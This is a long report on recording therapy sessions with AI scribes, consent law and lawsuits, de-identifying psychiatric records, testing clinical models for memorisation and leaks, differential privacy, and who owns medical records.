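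The named critics are a few clinicians, including at least one negotiator for a union that was in a contract dispute, which included a one-day strike over AI in March 2026. Their accounts can't show how common the pressure is. But Kaiser's reply doesn't contradict their main complaint, since a retention limit can exist without therapists knowing about it. Kaiser could add the limit it gave to a journalist to the script that therapists use with patients.

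The time savings may also be smaller than the argument suggests. Kaiser researchers reported that scribes saved clinicians in Northern California more than 15,700 hours in a year. If that figure covers the same 2.5 million uses, the saving was about 23 seconds per use. Therapists who write long notes may save much more, so the hypothetical provider should measure the savings in its own clinics before deciding that they justify recording therapy.

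### All-party consent and the lawsuits

A business associate contract can make it lawful under HIPAA to share a recording with a vendor, but wiretapping law governs whether anyone may record the conversation. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough, unless the recording is made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The clinician's own consent to using a scribe would therefore normally be enough. Some states, including California and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent, meaning everyone in a confidential conversation must agree.

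Where the law requires everyone in a therapy session to consent to recording, "everyone" can include a partner, a parent or an interpreter. In group therapy, one member's refusal is enough to rule out recording. If a video session crosses state lines, the cautious course is to follow the stricter state's rule. California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, so 2,000 unlawful recordings could in principle lead to claims of $10 million.

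The first case against a user of Abridge came in California. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that a San Diego patient sued Sharp in late November 2025 after learning from his notes that his appointment that July had been recorded. According to Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*, he alleges that the clinic marked patients as having consented when nobody had asked them. Sharp told the news site ArcaMax that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but that it couldn't comment on pending litigation.

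In April 2026, patients filed a proposed class action against two more Californian organisations, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, the trade outlet TechTarget reported. The complaint relies on state privacy law and the federal Wiretap Act. Sutter responded that it takes patient privacy seriously, according to Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company. The Sharp case was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered the second suit. EMARKETER also noted that Abridge's website offers clinicians a consent script. The script begins "I will be using a tool", so patients are told the tool will be used before they are asked to agree.

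Two more suits followed in November 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports on a class action involving Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh. The suit alleges that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The network's parent company, Highmark Health, also owns an insurer. When Abridge (2025) announced the rollout at the network's offices and hospitals, it also mentioned a tool for prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of treatment, "at the point of conversation". Patients who fear losing insurance over a psychiatric diagnosis would want to know about any use of recordings for prior authorisation before agreeing to be recorded.

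The other suit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) describes a federal complaint by a mother, identified as Jane Doe, who says nobody told the family about the recording. Her two children's care included mental health services, according to Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026). The complaint alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents for this. She is seeking damages and a court order to stop the hospital from using the tool. The hospital said it strongly disputes the allegations.

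Van Alstin writes that the Dayton case has class-action status, but courts normally decide that well after a suit begins, so the plaintiffs are more likely still seeking it. Ohio requires only one party's consent, so recording without the parents' agreement wouldn't by itself break the state's wiretapping law. The case may therefore depend more on what happened to the recordings afterwards. All these claims are still allegations, but providers can already learn from them that they need better evidence of a real conversation about consent than a sentence the software adds to every note.

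### State laws on AI in therapy

In August 2025, Illinois went beyond wiretapping law with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, but lets licensed professionals use it for support tasks such as preparing notes. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the professional must tell the patient in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the patient or a legally authorised representative must consent.

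The act defines consent as a specific written agreement, which can be electronic and which the patient can revoke. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, so a line in a general intake form is unlikely to be enough. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the act may not cover psychiatrists. Even so, using the same consent form for every session would be simpler and fairer.

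The notice Illinois requires covers the use of AI and its purpose, but the act doesn't expressly require it to state how long the vendor keeps the audio or who can listen to it. Patients in the New York survey wanted these details. A provider could therefore give the required notice and still omit the information most likely to change patients' minds.

Maine and Colorado have also passed laws that ban using AI to record or transcribe therapy without the patient's consent, according to Proof News. A provider working in several states should check who each state's law covers and whether it requires written consent.

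### A procedure for recording sessions

Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients about recording before the visit and confirming their consent in the room. They want patients to opt in, separately from their general consent to treatment. They also suggest letting patients agree to recording in some contexts but not others. The hypothetical provider could start with routine follow-up appointments and exclude trauma therapy, crisis visits and any assessment that might lead to detention.

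#### What to say before recording

A few days before the appointment, the provider sends a consent form and a one-page notice that answers the questions in the table above. This also saves time in the session. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 17 Toronto family doctors described the demands of introducing the scribe and getting consent, which used up limited consultation time.

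At the start of the session, before switching anything on, the therapist can say:

> "I'd like to use software that records our session and drafts my notes. The recording goes to a company called [name], which deletes it after [number] days. The company [may/may not] use it to improve its products. I check the notes before they go into your record. You can say no, and I'll write the notes myself. If you say yes, you can ask me to stop at any time. Would you like me to use the software today?"

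Asking for consent this way takes about half a minute. The request doesn't mention the therapist's workload, so the patient can decline without having to refuse a favour. Everyone else in the room must answer too. The therapist then records the answer and the date, rather than leaving this to the software.

#### How to pause

The device should stay in view, with a light or screen that shows when it is recording. The therapist should pause it whenever the patient asks or someone else comes in, and offer to pause it if the patient seems to be holding back. It helps to tell the patient that the recording has stopped and to ask again before restarting it. The provider should test beforehand whether the pause button stops audio from reaching the vendor, and find out how to delete what the device has already sent.

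Pausing the recording also leaves a gap in the draft note. If a patient asks for a pause and then talks about a plan for suicide, the most important part of the session will be missing, and the therapist must write it up by hand straight afterwards.

#### When a patient refuses or lacks capacity

If the patient refuses, the therapist writes the notes in the usual way and doesn't ask for a reason. The provider should save the refusal so that the patient doesn't have to repeat it at every visit. Therapists should also be able to decline without it counting against them in a review of late notes.

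To check capacity, the therapist can ask the patient to explain in their own words what will be recorded, who will get it and what happens if they say no. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which roughly half of patients hospitalised with acute schizophrenia were impaired in at least one element of decision-making competence. They add that capacity can change even within a consultation. On an acute ward, the scribe should therefore be off by default. If a patient who agreed becomes too unwell to follow what is happening, the therapist should stop recording and later ask the patient whether to keep what was already recorded.

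Bokhari and colleagues raise the possibility of surrogate consent, and the Illinois act allows a representative to agree on the patient's behalf. But a clinician can always write the note without the scribe, so there is rarely a good reason to record patients who can't consent for themselves. The device could also frighten a patient who already believes that people are listening in.

#### How to check the draft

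The clinician should check the draft the same day, while the session is fresh and the audio still exists. Bokhari and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-written notes that found invented content in about 1.5% of nearly 13,000 sentences, and an omission rate of 3.5%. If a psychiatric note has 40 sentences and errors fall at random, about 45% of notes would contain some invented content.

Some errors are especially likely in psychiatry. One draft in Dubai described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. Another recorded that a patient had "denied auditory hallucinations" after the psychiatrist asked about hearing voices. That was a fair translation, but Bokhari and colleagues warn that the same phrase could appear when nobody had asked. An audio-only scribe also misses what people don't say aloud. In Toronto, 14 of the 17 doctors described it leaving out implicit information such as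 gestures, and ten described notes with unintended content, such as casual remarks about family members.

Suppose an AI scribe's draft reads: "Denied auditory hallucinations. Affect euphoric. Reports that her sister Anna is having an affair with a colleague at the school where both teach." The therapist didn't ask about voices, and the patient was tearful for much of the session. The signed note might read: "Tearful. Distressed by a conflict in the family. Hallucinations not assessed." This version corrects both errors and keeps the sister's private life out of a file that other staff can open.

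The clinician should check every statement about suicide, self-harm, medication and diagnosis against memory or the audio, because a mistake there could change the patient's treatment. The provider can have a second clinician compare a small sample of signed notes with the recordings before deletion, if those patients have agreed. If the same error keeps recurring, the provider should change the template or stop using the scribe for that kind of session.

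## De-identifying records and testing models for leaks

Before the hypothetical provider can train its suicide model, its data team has to copy records out of the EHR. The copy creates two new risks for patients. Someone who reads it might work out whom it describes, and the trained model might reveal facts about patients to people who have never seen the copy. De-identification means removing or altering details so that nobody can readily tie a record to a person. It reduces both risks but doesn't eliminate either.

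### The Vastaamo breach

Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, kept therapists' notes together with patients' names, contact details and national identity numbers. It protected these records so poorly that an attacker copied them over the internet. In October 2020 the attacker demanded 40 bitcoin from the company, then worth about €450,000, and began posting patients' records online. When the company didn't pay, the attacker emailed patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each, or €500 if they delayed. Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 in 2021, when the company was already bankrupt.

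The attacker could blackmail thousands of people at once because the stolen data linked the notes to names and contact details. With a de-identified copy, the attacker would first have had to work out who each patient was. De-identification gives less protection against a relative, colleague or journalist looking for one particular person. It also does not protect the original records, which the provider still needs for care and must secure separately.

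### HIPAA's two methods

HIPAA's privacy rules stop applying to records that a provider has de-identified by either of two methods.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the provider removes 18 types of identifier and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* lists the types, which include names, places smaller than a state, all parts of dates except the year, ages over 89, phone numbers, medical record numbers and any other unique identifying characteristic. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* that this last category covers local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital.

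Under expert determination, a qualified person, often a statistician, certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small and documents why. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) explains that Safe Harbor carries less legal risk because the law sets out what to remove. It also notes that Safe Harbor can remove details researchers need, whereas an expert can adjust the requirements to the context.

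Dates are important for predicting suicide attempts, because risk is high in the weeks after discharge from a psychiatric ward. Safe Harbor would remove the dates of the discharge and any later attempt. The data team can keep the timing by first converting dates into intervals, such as "nine days after discharge".

### When a life story identifies the patient

Both methods are harder to apply to psychiatric notes than to tables. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor was designed for tabular data and ignores how details can combine to hint at a patient's identity.

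Suppose software has removed everything on the list from a note, which now reads: "Head teacher, off work since her son drowned on a school trip. Her husband, a vicar, found her after the overdose." A state with 5 million adults might have 1,000 women who are head teachers. If one in 50 of them has lost a child, 20 remain. If one in 200 women is married to a member of the clergy, the expected number who match both details by chance is 0.1, so the patient is probably the only one. Anyone who read about the drowning in a newspaper could name her.

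Palacios and colleagues cite a study that used news stories to identify patients in much sparser records. The hospital discharge data, from Washington State, included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. The researchers still matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* similarly warns that a remark in psychiatric text about press coverage of an accident could reveal who the patient was.

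An expert can take such clues into account, but has to judge what a likely reader already knows. For therapy notes, that reader might be a former partner who knows most of the story. An expert also cannot read an archive of 500,000 notes. The practical alternative is to restrict access to the notes, so that the expert certifies them only for a few approved researchers on a secure system and not for the general public.

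At least one set of de-identified psychiatric records is no longer available to researchers because of privacy concerns. The CEGS N-GRID collection contained initial psychiatric evaluations from the US hospital group Partners Healthcare, according to *Assessing the severity of positive valence symptoms in initial psychiatric evaluation records*. Teams used it in a 2016 competition to test de-identification software. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* reports that the collection was later withdrawn from circulation.

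### How many identifiers software misses

People often miss identifiers when they search records by hand. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a test in which 14 clinicians each found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers in 130 notes. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested nine software systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group, and the best came close to clinicians' accuracy. Smaller language models often removed too much or made up text.

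The number of identifiers left behind depends on the software's recall, the share it finds, and on how many there were to begin with:

identifiers left = notes × identifiers per note × (1 − recall)

The table applies this to two studies from 2026. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested DeidSharp, a free tool that combines fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model. Palacios and colleagues compared eight language models on children's cancer notes, and the table gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate overall.

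| Notes tested | Identifiers per note | Recall | Left in a million such notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care nursing notes (Burkin) | 0.7 | 98.9% | About 7,700 |
| Hospital discharge summaries (Burkin) | 59 | 95.3% | About 2.8 million |
| Children's cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues) | 53 | 96.0% | About 2.1 million |

The large gap between the first row and the others comes mostly from the length and content of the notes. At 98.9% recall, de-identifying a million notes like the cancer notes would still leave about 600,000 identifiers. A psychiatric assessment that covers a patient's family, schools, jobs and previous hospitals is likely to be closer to the cancer notes than to a short nursing note.

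Most of the leftover identifiers would not reveal a patient on their own. In the cancer notes, 72% of identifiers were dates. Names are more serious, and nearly all of DeidSharp's misses in the discharge summaries were names. The original identifiers in these summaries had been blanked out, and Burkin filled the blanks with invented details. Where it was unclear what a blank had stood for, Burkin inserted a name, and DeidSharp found only 89.2% of these names. Some of the misses may therefore reflect how Burkin built the test.

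The true number of identifiers left could also be higher, because these scores assume that the human annotators found every identifier. In the cancer notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifiers.

A provider can improve on these results with little effort by telling the software about local terms. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed in the cancer notes, 61 were local terms, mostly abbreviations for institutions and names of buildings. When Palacios and colleagues added the main types to the instructions, that number fell to 13. Similarly, *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that the trust behind CRIS developed for its own records. The hypothetical provider could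 list its wards, crisis teams and supported housing, along with the nicknames staff use for them.

It should also check a sample of its own notes by hand, because neither study in the table used psychiatric notes and accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar text. Burkin cites a model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

Removing more text lowers the risk but makes the notes less useful. The version of DeidSharp that found 98.9% of identifiers in the nursing notes had a precision of about 54%, so nearly half of what it removed wasn't an identifier. Another option, called hiding in plain sight, is to replace identifiers with realistic fakes. A reader then can't easily tell a real name that the software missed from the thousands of invented ones around it, although the method doesn't disguise a distinctive life story.

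### How a trained model can leak

Someone who never sees the records may still learn about patients by querying a model trained on them. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Membership inference** reveals that a person's record was in the training data. If the provider trained a model only on patients in its substance use programme, this alone would show that the person had been treated there.
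- **Attribute disclosure** reveals a further fact about someone the attacker already knows something about, such as a psychiatric diagnosis.
- **Reconstruction** recovers part of the record itself, such as a sequence of admissions or a passage from a note.

A model that returns only a risk score reveals less to an attacker than one that writes text or predicts a patient's future events.

A model can also reveal a correct diagnosis without having memorised it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom suggesting tuberculosis is a sound clinical inference. If the details given for the same patient mention only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model still suggests tuberculosis because the patient's training record included it, the model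 has memorised the diagnosis. In psychiatry, a model can suggest bipolar disorder for someone who takes lithium by inference, as a pharmacist could, because lithium is a standard treatment for it.

A model may harm a patient by revealing a correct diagnosis, whether it memorised the diagnosis or inferred it from a prescription. Removing the patient's record from the training data can stop the model from repeating what it memorised, but it won't stop the model from making the inference.

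### Testing a model trained on coded histories

Tonekaboni and colleagues developed six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of de-identified US hospital records. The model works with patients' coded histories rather than notes. Given the start of a history, it generates a likely continuation.

One test directly concerned mental health. The researchers took part of each patient's history, removed any codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis, and had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained a sensitive mental health diagnosis. The list of sensitive diagnoses included schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, personality disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder and anorexia, but not depression. About 6% of patients had one of the listed diagnoses.

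| Information given to the model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Patients correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.604 | None flagged | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.004 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.007 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 0.724 | 0.721 | 0.114 | 202 |

AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with such a diagnosis above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 50 codes, the model flagged about 280 patients, 202 of whom had a sensitive diagnosis, but it missed nearly 89% of the patients who had one. An attacker could therefore partly trust a positive result but couldn't use the model to find most of the patients with a sensitive diagnosis.

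These results don't show that the model memorised the 202 diagnoses. A model that had learned general medical patterns would also do better with more codes, because fifty codes can contain many indirect clues. To distinguish this from memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues would need to run the same test on patients outside the training data. If the model did equally well on those patients, memorisation could not explain its success. They don't report that comparison for this test.

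They did look at individual cases. They considered the model's prediction of HIV reasonable for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They flagged this case for further checks because the history contained no clear sign of it. The prediction isn't strong evidence of memorisation, though, since heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

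The other five tests found little sign of a general leak:

- **Whole histories.** The researchers compared generated histories with the real ones for 3,000 training patients. They scored each pair by how far the codes differed in clinical meaning and timing. The histories matched better when the model had more information, but the closest matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests, often with normal results.
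- **Internal summaries.** They trained a second model to predict sensitive diagnoses from the numerical summaries that EHRMamba2 makes of each patient. Its AUROC stayed around 0.5.
- **Membership.** Scores for 10,000 patients differed slightly between those inside and outside the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Changed details.** They altered a patient's age and left the other codes alone. If a prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have tied it to one person. In the two examples they describe in detail, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.
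- **Small groups.** They tested people over 85 and patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the data. They found no memorised cases among the older patients. Two rare codes led the model to predict sensitive conditions, but one was for a mild manic episode, which already gives the condition away.

Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the test of changed details by running it on a toy model they had built to memorise one pattern. The model produced a rare code every time it received the memorised starting sequence, but only about 2.5% of the time when they changed the first digit. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation.

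### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between training patients and patients held back from training. They trained a similar type of model on the coded histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, then tested it on both groups.

For depression, they chose 300 patients with the diagnosis from each group. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data, leaving out the depression code, and generated 20 continuations per patient. At the model's best-performing stage of training, 16.4% of continuations for training patients contained depression, compared with 16.8% for held-back patients. A patient's presence in the training data therefore gave an attacker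 no measurable advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.6 percentage points lower for training patients to 1.6 points higher, so the test could have missed a small effect.

It could also have missed diagnoses that appear late in a long history, because each continuation stopped after 1,000 codes. About a third of the patients with depression had no depression code among the first 1,000 codes in their history.

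The second test used planted labels, which researchers call canaries. Stibbe and colleagues added a random A or B to the end of every patient's history and trained another copy of the model. The letter was unrelated to the patient's medical history, so the model could beat chance only by retaining something about that patient. The AUROC for recovering the letters rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best stage. For held-back patients it was 0.500, which is what guessing would give.

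This is good evidence that the model memorised something, but the effect was weak. At the best stage, the model gave the correct letter a probability above 75% for one of the 228,508 training patients, and gave the wrong letter a similarly high probability for one other. A model that the team deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered the letters almost perfectly. A small provider that trains a large model for too long could therefore have a much more serious problem than these average results suggest.

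### Language models trained on clinical notes

Models trained on text have leaked far more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025, published in Nature Communications in June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system to diagnose disease. They left the identifiers in to measure what leaked. Training raised one model's diagnostic accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%, but the same model reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 responses, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

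The researchers also read 200 responses that overlapped substantially with the original records. They found 98 sensitive details that standard lists of identifiers don't cover, including histories of substance use and family trauma. Removing every listed identifier would still leave such details in the training data.

The amount that leaked depended on how much of the record the attacker already had. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a record, 2.3% of its responses copied at least 30 tokens in a row. With 500 tokens, the figure was 28.2%, compared with 7.2% before the model was trained on these records. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. In a second model, copying increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

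An attacker may be able to extract sensitive information from a model without having any part of the patient's record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from small family practices. Given public facts such as a patient's age and occupation, the model identified sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when the researchers supplied the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, 95.9% of responses contained text copied from that patient's notes. The AUROC was 0.91 for identifying a past abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

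Anyone who sees an appointment reminder, including an abusive partner, could have most of this information. The result is close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Some of the copying was harmless, because 36% of the copied tokens came from standard templates.

### What the studies don't show about therapy notes

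None of these models was trained on therapy notes. The reassuring results come from coded hospital histories, where a diagnosis of depression is a standard code shared by thousands of patients. They can't show that a model trained on therapists' accounts of abuse, affairs or suicidal plans would be equally safe. The alarming results come from notes that still contained names, so they probably overstate what would leak from carefully de-identified notes.

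Repetition in therapy notes could make memorisation worse. A therapist who sees someone weekly may describe the same events dozens of times, or copy part of the last note into the next. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy of a passage can add up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Standard software for removing duplicates leaves near-copies in place.

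Outside researchers will find it hard to test whether models trained on therapy notes leak them, because they can rarely get the data. Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 datasets in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* and found that many were private or available only on request. A provider that trains a model on therapy notes will therefore have to do its own testing.

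### Comparing technical safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | People taking copies of records away | A researcher recognises a patient, or exports a model that has memorised facts | Staff to approve projects and check exports |
| Local model | Notes going to an outside company | The model memorises its training data | Hardware and technical staff |
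| Federated training | Several providers pooling their records in one place | The shared updates or the final model leak | Coordination and matching data formats |
| Synthetic records | People handling real records | The invented records copy real patients | Loss of unusual but important patterns |
| Differential privacy | A model depending heavily on one patient | Facts that recur across many patients' records leak | Lower accuracy, especially for rare events |

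Staff who run a secure research environment, such as the one that houses CRIS, usually check tables and charts before letting researchers take them out. They should check trained models too, because a model file can contain memorised text that a reviewer looking only for patient records would miss.

Local models have become practical for many tasks. Burkin's main language model ran on one workstation and took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note, fast enough to process a million short notes in under five days. Chuang, Mody and colleagues used small local models to find information in dental notes in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). The best scored 0.864 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, though the method still needs testing elsewhere. An outside service can also be lawful with the right contract. Palacios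 and colleagues used one under an agreement that barred it from keeping the notes or training on them.

In federated training, each provider trains the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model, which the coordinator combines with those from other providers. This could help two hospitals that can't lawfully pool their files. But the changes can reveal information about the records, so the hospitals may need to encrypt them or add noise.

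Synthetic records are invented but imitate the patterns in real ones. They suit software testing and staff training, but the model that generates them may copy details from real patients' records. Researchers who generated artificial mental health records started with de-identified notes, left out the rarest words, and then checked whether the model reproduced unusual phrases from its training data. A provider should run a similar check before sharing synthetic notes, particularly for patients with rare histories.

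### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one patient's data can affect the result of an analysis. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other doesn't. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

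Including the patient's record can't make any result much more likely than it would have been without it. Epsilon (ε) limits this increase, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training data. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, and to 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. A vendor's claim that its model is "differentially private" therefore means little unless the vendor also states ε.

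The provider should also ask whether the guarantee covers a whole patient or a single note. If ε is 0.1 per note and a patient has 100 therapy notes, the guarantee for that patient may be as weak as ε = 10.

To achieve this protection, engineers limit each patient's influence during training and add random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, as a simple count shows. If the provider publishes the number of patients who attempted suicide in a year, a standard method adds an error with a typical size of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14 patients, which hardly matters for a provider-wide total of 550 but makes the figure useless for a clinic that had six.

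Models lose accuracy in a similar way. The noise affects rare patterns most, which is a serious drawback when predicting suicide attempts, which are rare. It can also make a model less accurate for small minority groups. The loss of accuracy depends on the data, so the team should train the model with and without the noise and compare how many attempts each version correctly predicts.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent sound inferences, such as linking lithium to bipolar disorder, and it doesn't reliably hide a therapist's name that appears in hundreds of patients' files. In one experiment, language models trained with differential privacy still produced notes containing identifiers, so differential privacy can't replace de-identification.

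### Choosing safeguards for the suicide model

The hypothetical provider could train its first suicide prediction model on de-identified coded histories, inside its own network, and let clinicians see only the resulting score. This keeps the notes, which are the most revealing text, out of the model and gives an attacker little to query. If the team later wants to use notes, it should first measure how much they improve predictions, because a small gain may not justify training on accounts of childhood abuse.

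If a team trains a language model on notes, it should protect the model as strictly as the notes themselves. Before anyone outside the project can query the model, the team should prompt it with only the details a relative or colleague might know, and compare what it reveals about patients whose notes were used in training with what it reveals about patients whose notes were held back. The team can also train a test version on notes with planted labels and check whether it reveals them. It should look at the worst individual results as well as the averages, because a model that is safe for 49,990 of 50,000 patients could still expose the other ten.

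## Settling who controls the data and who may profit from it

Even if a model leaks nothing, a company can sell or reuse it in ways that patients never expected. Before the hypothetical provider signs with a vendor, it has to settle what each side may do with the records and with anything built from them. The law rarely gives one answer to the common question of who owns the record, because it deals separately with the file, the patient's rights in it, the provider's duties to look after it, and any model trained on it.

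### The file and the patient's rights in it

US state laws that name an owner of the medical record usually name the provider. Health Information & the Law's *Who Owns Medical Records*, a comparison of the 50 states, cites a 1935 Michigan case that held that X-ray negatives belonged to the physician who made them. New Hampshire is the only state that explicitly makes patients the owners, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who owns patient records?*. Under the New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Medical Records; Definitions* (2022), the patient owns the information in the record, but the provider still holds the record itself.

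Although the provider owns the file, it must keep the record secure, retain it for as long as the law requires and tell patients about breaches. It generally can't sell identifiable records without each patient's written authorisation.

HIPAA gives patients rights over their records, no matter who owns the file. Patients can get a copy, normally within 30 days, and have an electronic copy sent to someone else. They can also ask for corrections. The provider may refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. The GDPR gives similar rights of access and correction in the EU.

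These rights probably extend to a suicide risk score once clinicians use it, because HIPAA's right of access covers records used to make decisions about a patient. A score from a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the results, is less likely to qualify. If a patient gets an error in her record corrected, the provider should also recalculate her score and correct the training data.

A right to correct errors doesn't let a patient hide something true. *Ethical and Clinical Issues in Integrated Care Settings* describes a woman with bipolar disorder who asked for more pain relief after surgery. A nurse saw her diagnosis and suggested adjusting her lithium instead. The woman hadn't known that surgical staff could see her psychiatric history, and she asked her psychiatrist to remove it from the shared lists. Without it, surgical staff could have missed her lithium doses or prescribed a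 drug that interacts with lithium. HIPAA lets her ask for restricted access, but the provider can usually refuse.

### What happens when patients read their notes

US information-blocking rules, which took effect in April 2021, restrict practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. A provider that routinely delays releasing therapy progress notes may violate these rules. They don't cover psychotherapy notes kept separate from the rest of the medical record, and HIPAA doesn't give patients a right to see those notes.

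When patients ask for their own information, a clinician can generally withhold an ordinary note only to prevent danger to someone's life or physical safety. Expecting the note to upset the patient isn't enough. Clinicians have more leeway to withhold passages about other people.

The best-known test of open notes took place in primary care, not psychiatry. Delbanco, Walker and colleagues invited patients at three US health systems to read their doctors' notes. In 2012, they reported that at least three-quarters of the patients surveyed at each site felt more in control of their care, while between 1% and 8% reported confusion, worry or offence. In later interviews, US veterans in mental health care said they trusted their clinicians more when the notes matched what had happened in the session, and less when they didn't.

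These findings don't rule out harm to patients who are paranoid or acutely suicidal, and volunteers for such studies may be unusually comfortable with their notes. A controlling partner who knows the patient's password can also read the notes. *Patients as Agents in Behavioral Health Research and Service Provision* recommends encouraging patients to read their notes, talking to them about the content and checking whether it causes stress or anxiety.

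Open notes also affect the training data. Patients can spot mistakes that no data team would find, but clinicians who know patients will read a note may leave out a worrying impression. If the hypothetical provider opens its notes to patients midway through collecting training data, it should check whether clinicians began writing them differently.

### What the courts have and haven't recognised

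US courts have been reluctant to treat patients as owners of material taken from them. The leading case concerns cells from John Moore, who had his spleen removed in 1976 at a University of California hospital as treatment for leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to use part of the spleen for research but didn't tell him. Golde later developed a cell line from Moore's cells, and the university patented it. A company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

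In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests, but could not sue for the taking of his property. The majority feared that such property claims would hold back medical research. The court was deciding only whether Moore could sue, so it assumed his allegations were true.

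Golde had a duty to disclose because he was Moore's doctor, and the duty covered interests he already had when he recommended a procedure. By analogy, a therapist who wrote notes ten years ago with no thought of machine learning had nothing to disclose, but a psychiatrist who owns shares in a scribe company and suggests recording a session probably has to disclose those shares.

A second case dealt directly with records. The University of Chicago gave Google the records of every adult it treated between January 2010 and June 2016, for research on predicting medical events. The university had removed direct identifiers but left in dates of service and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former inpatient, sued, arguing that Google could identify patients by matching the dates of service with location data from their phones. He didn't allege that it had done so.

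In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found no support for a patient's claim to own his health data. It also rejected his argument that he had lost a royalty, because he had to show a loss of his own and not just a gain by Google. His admission form had said that research might have commercial value and that he would receive none of it.

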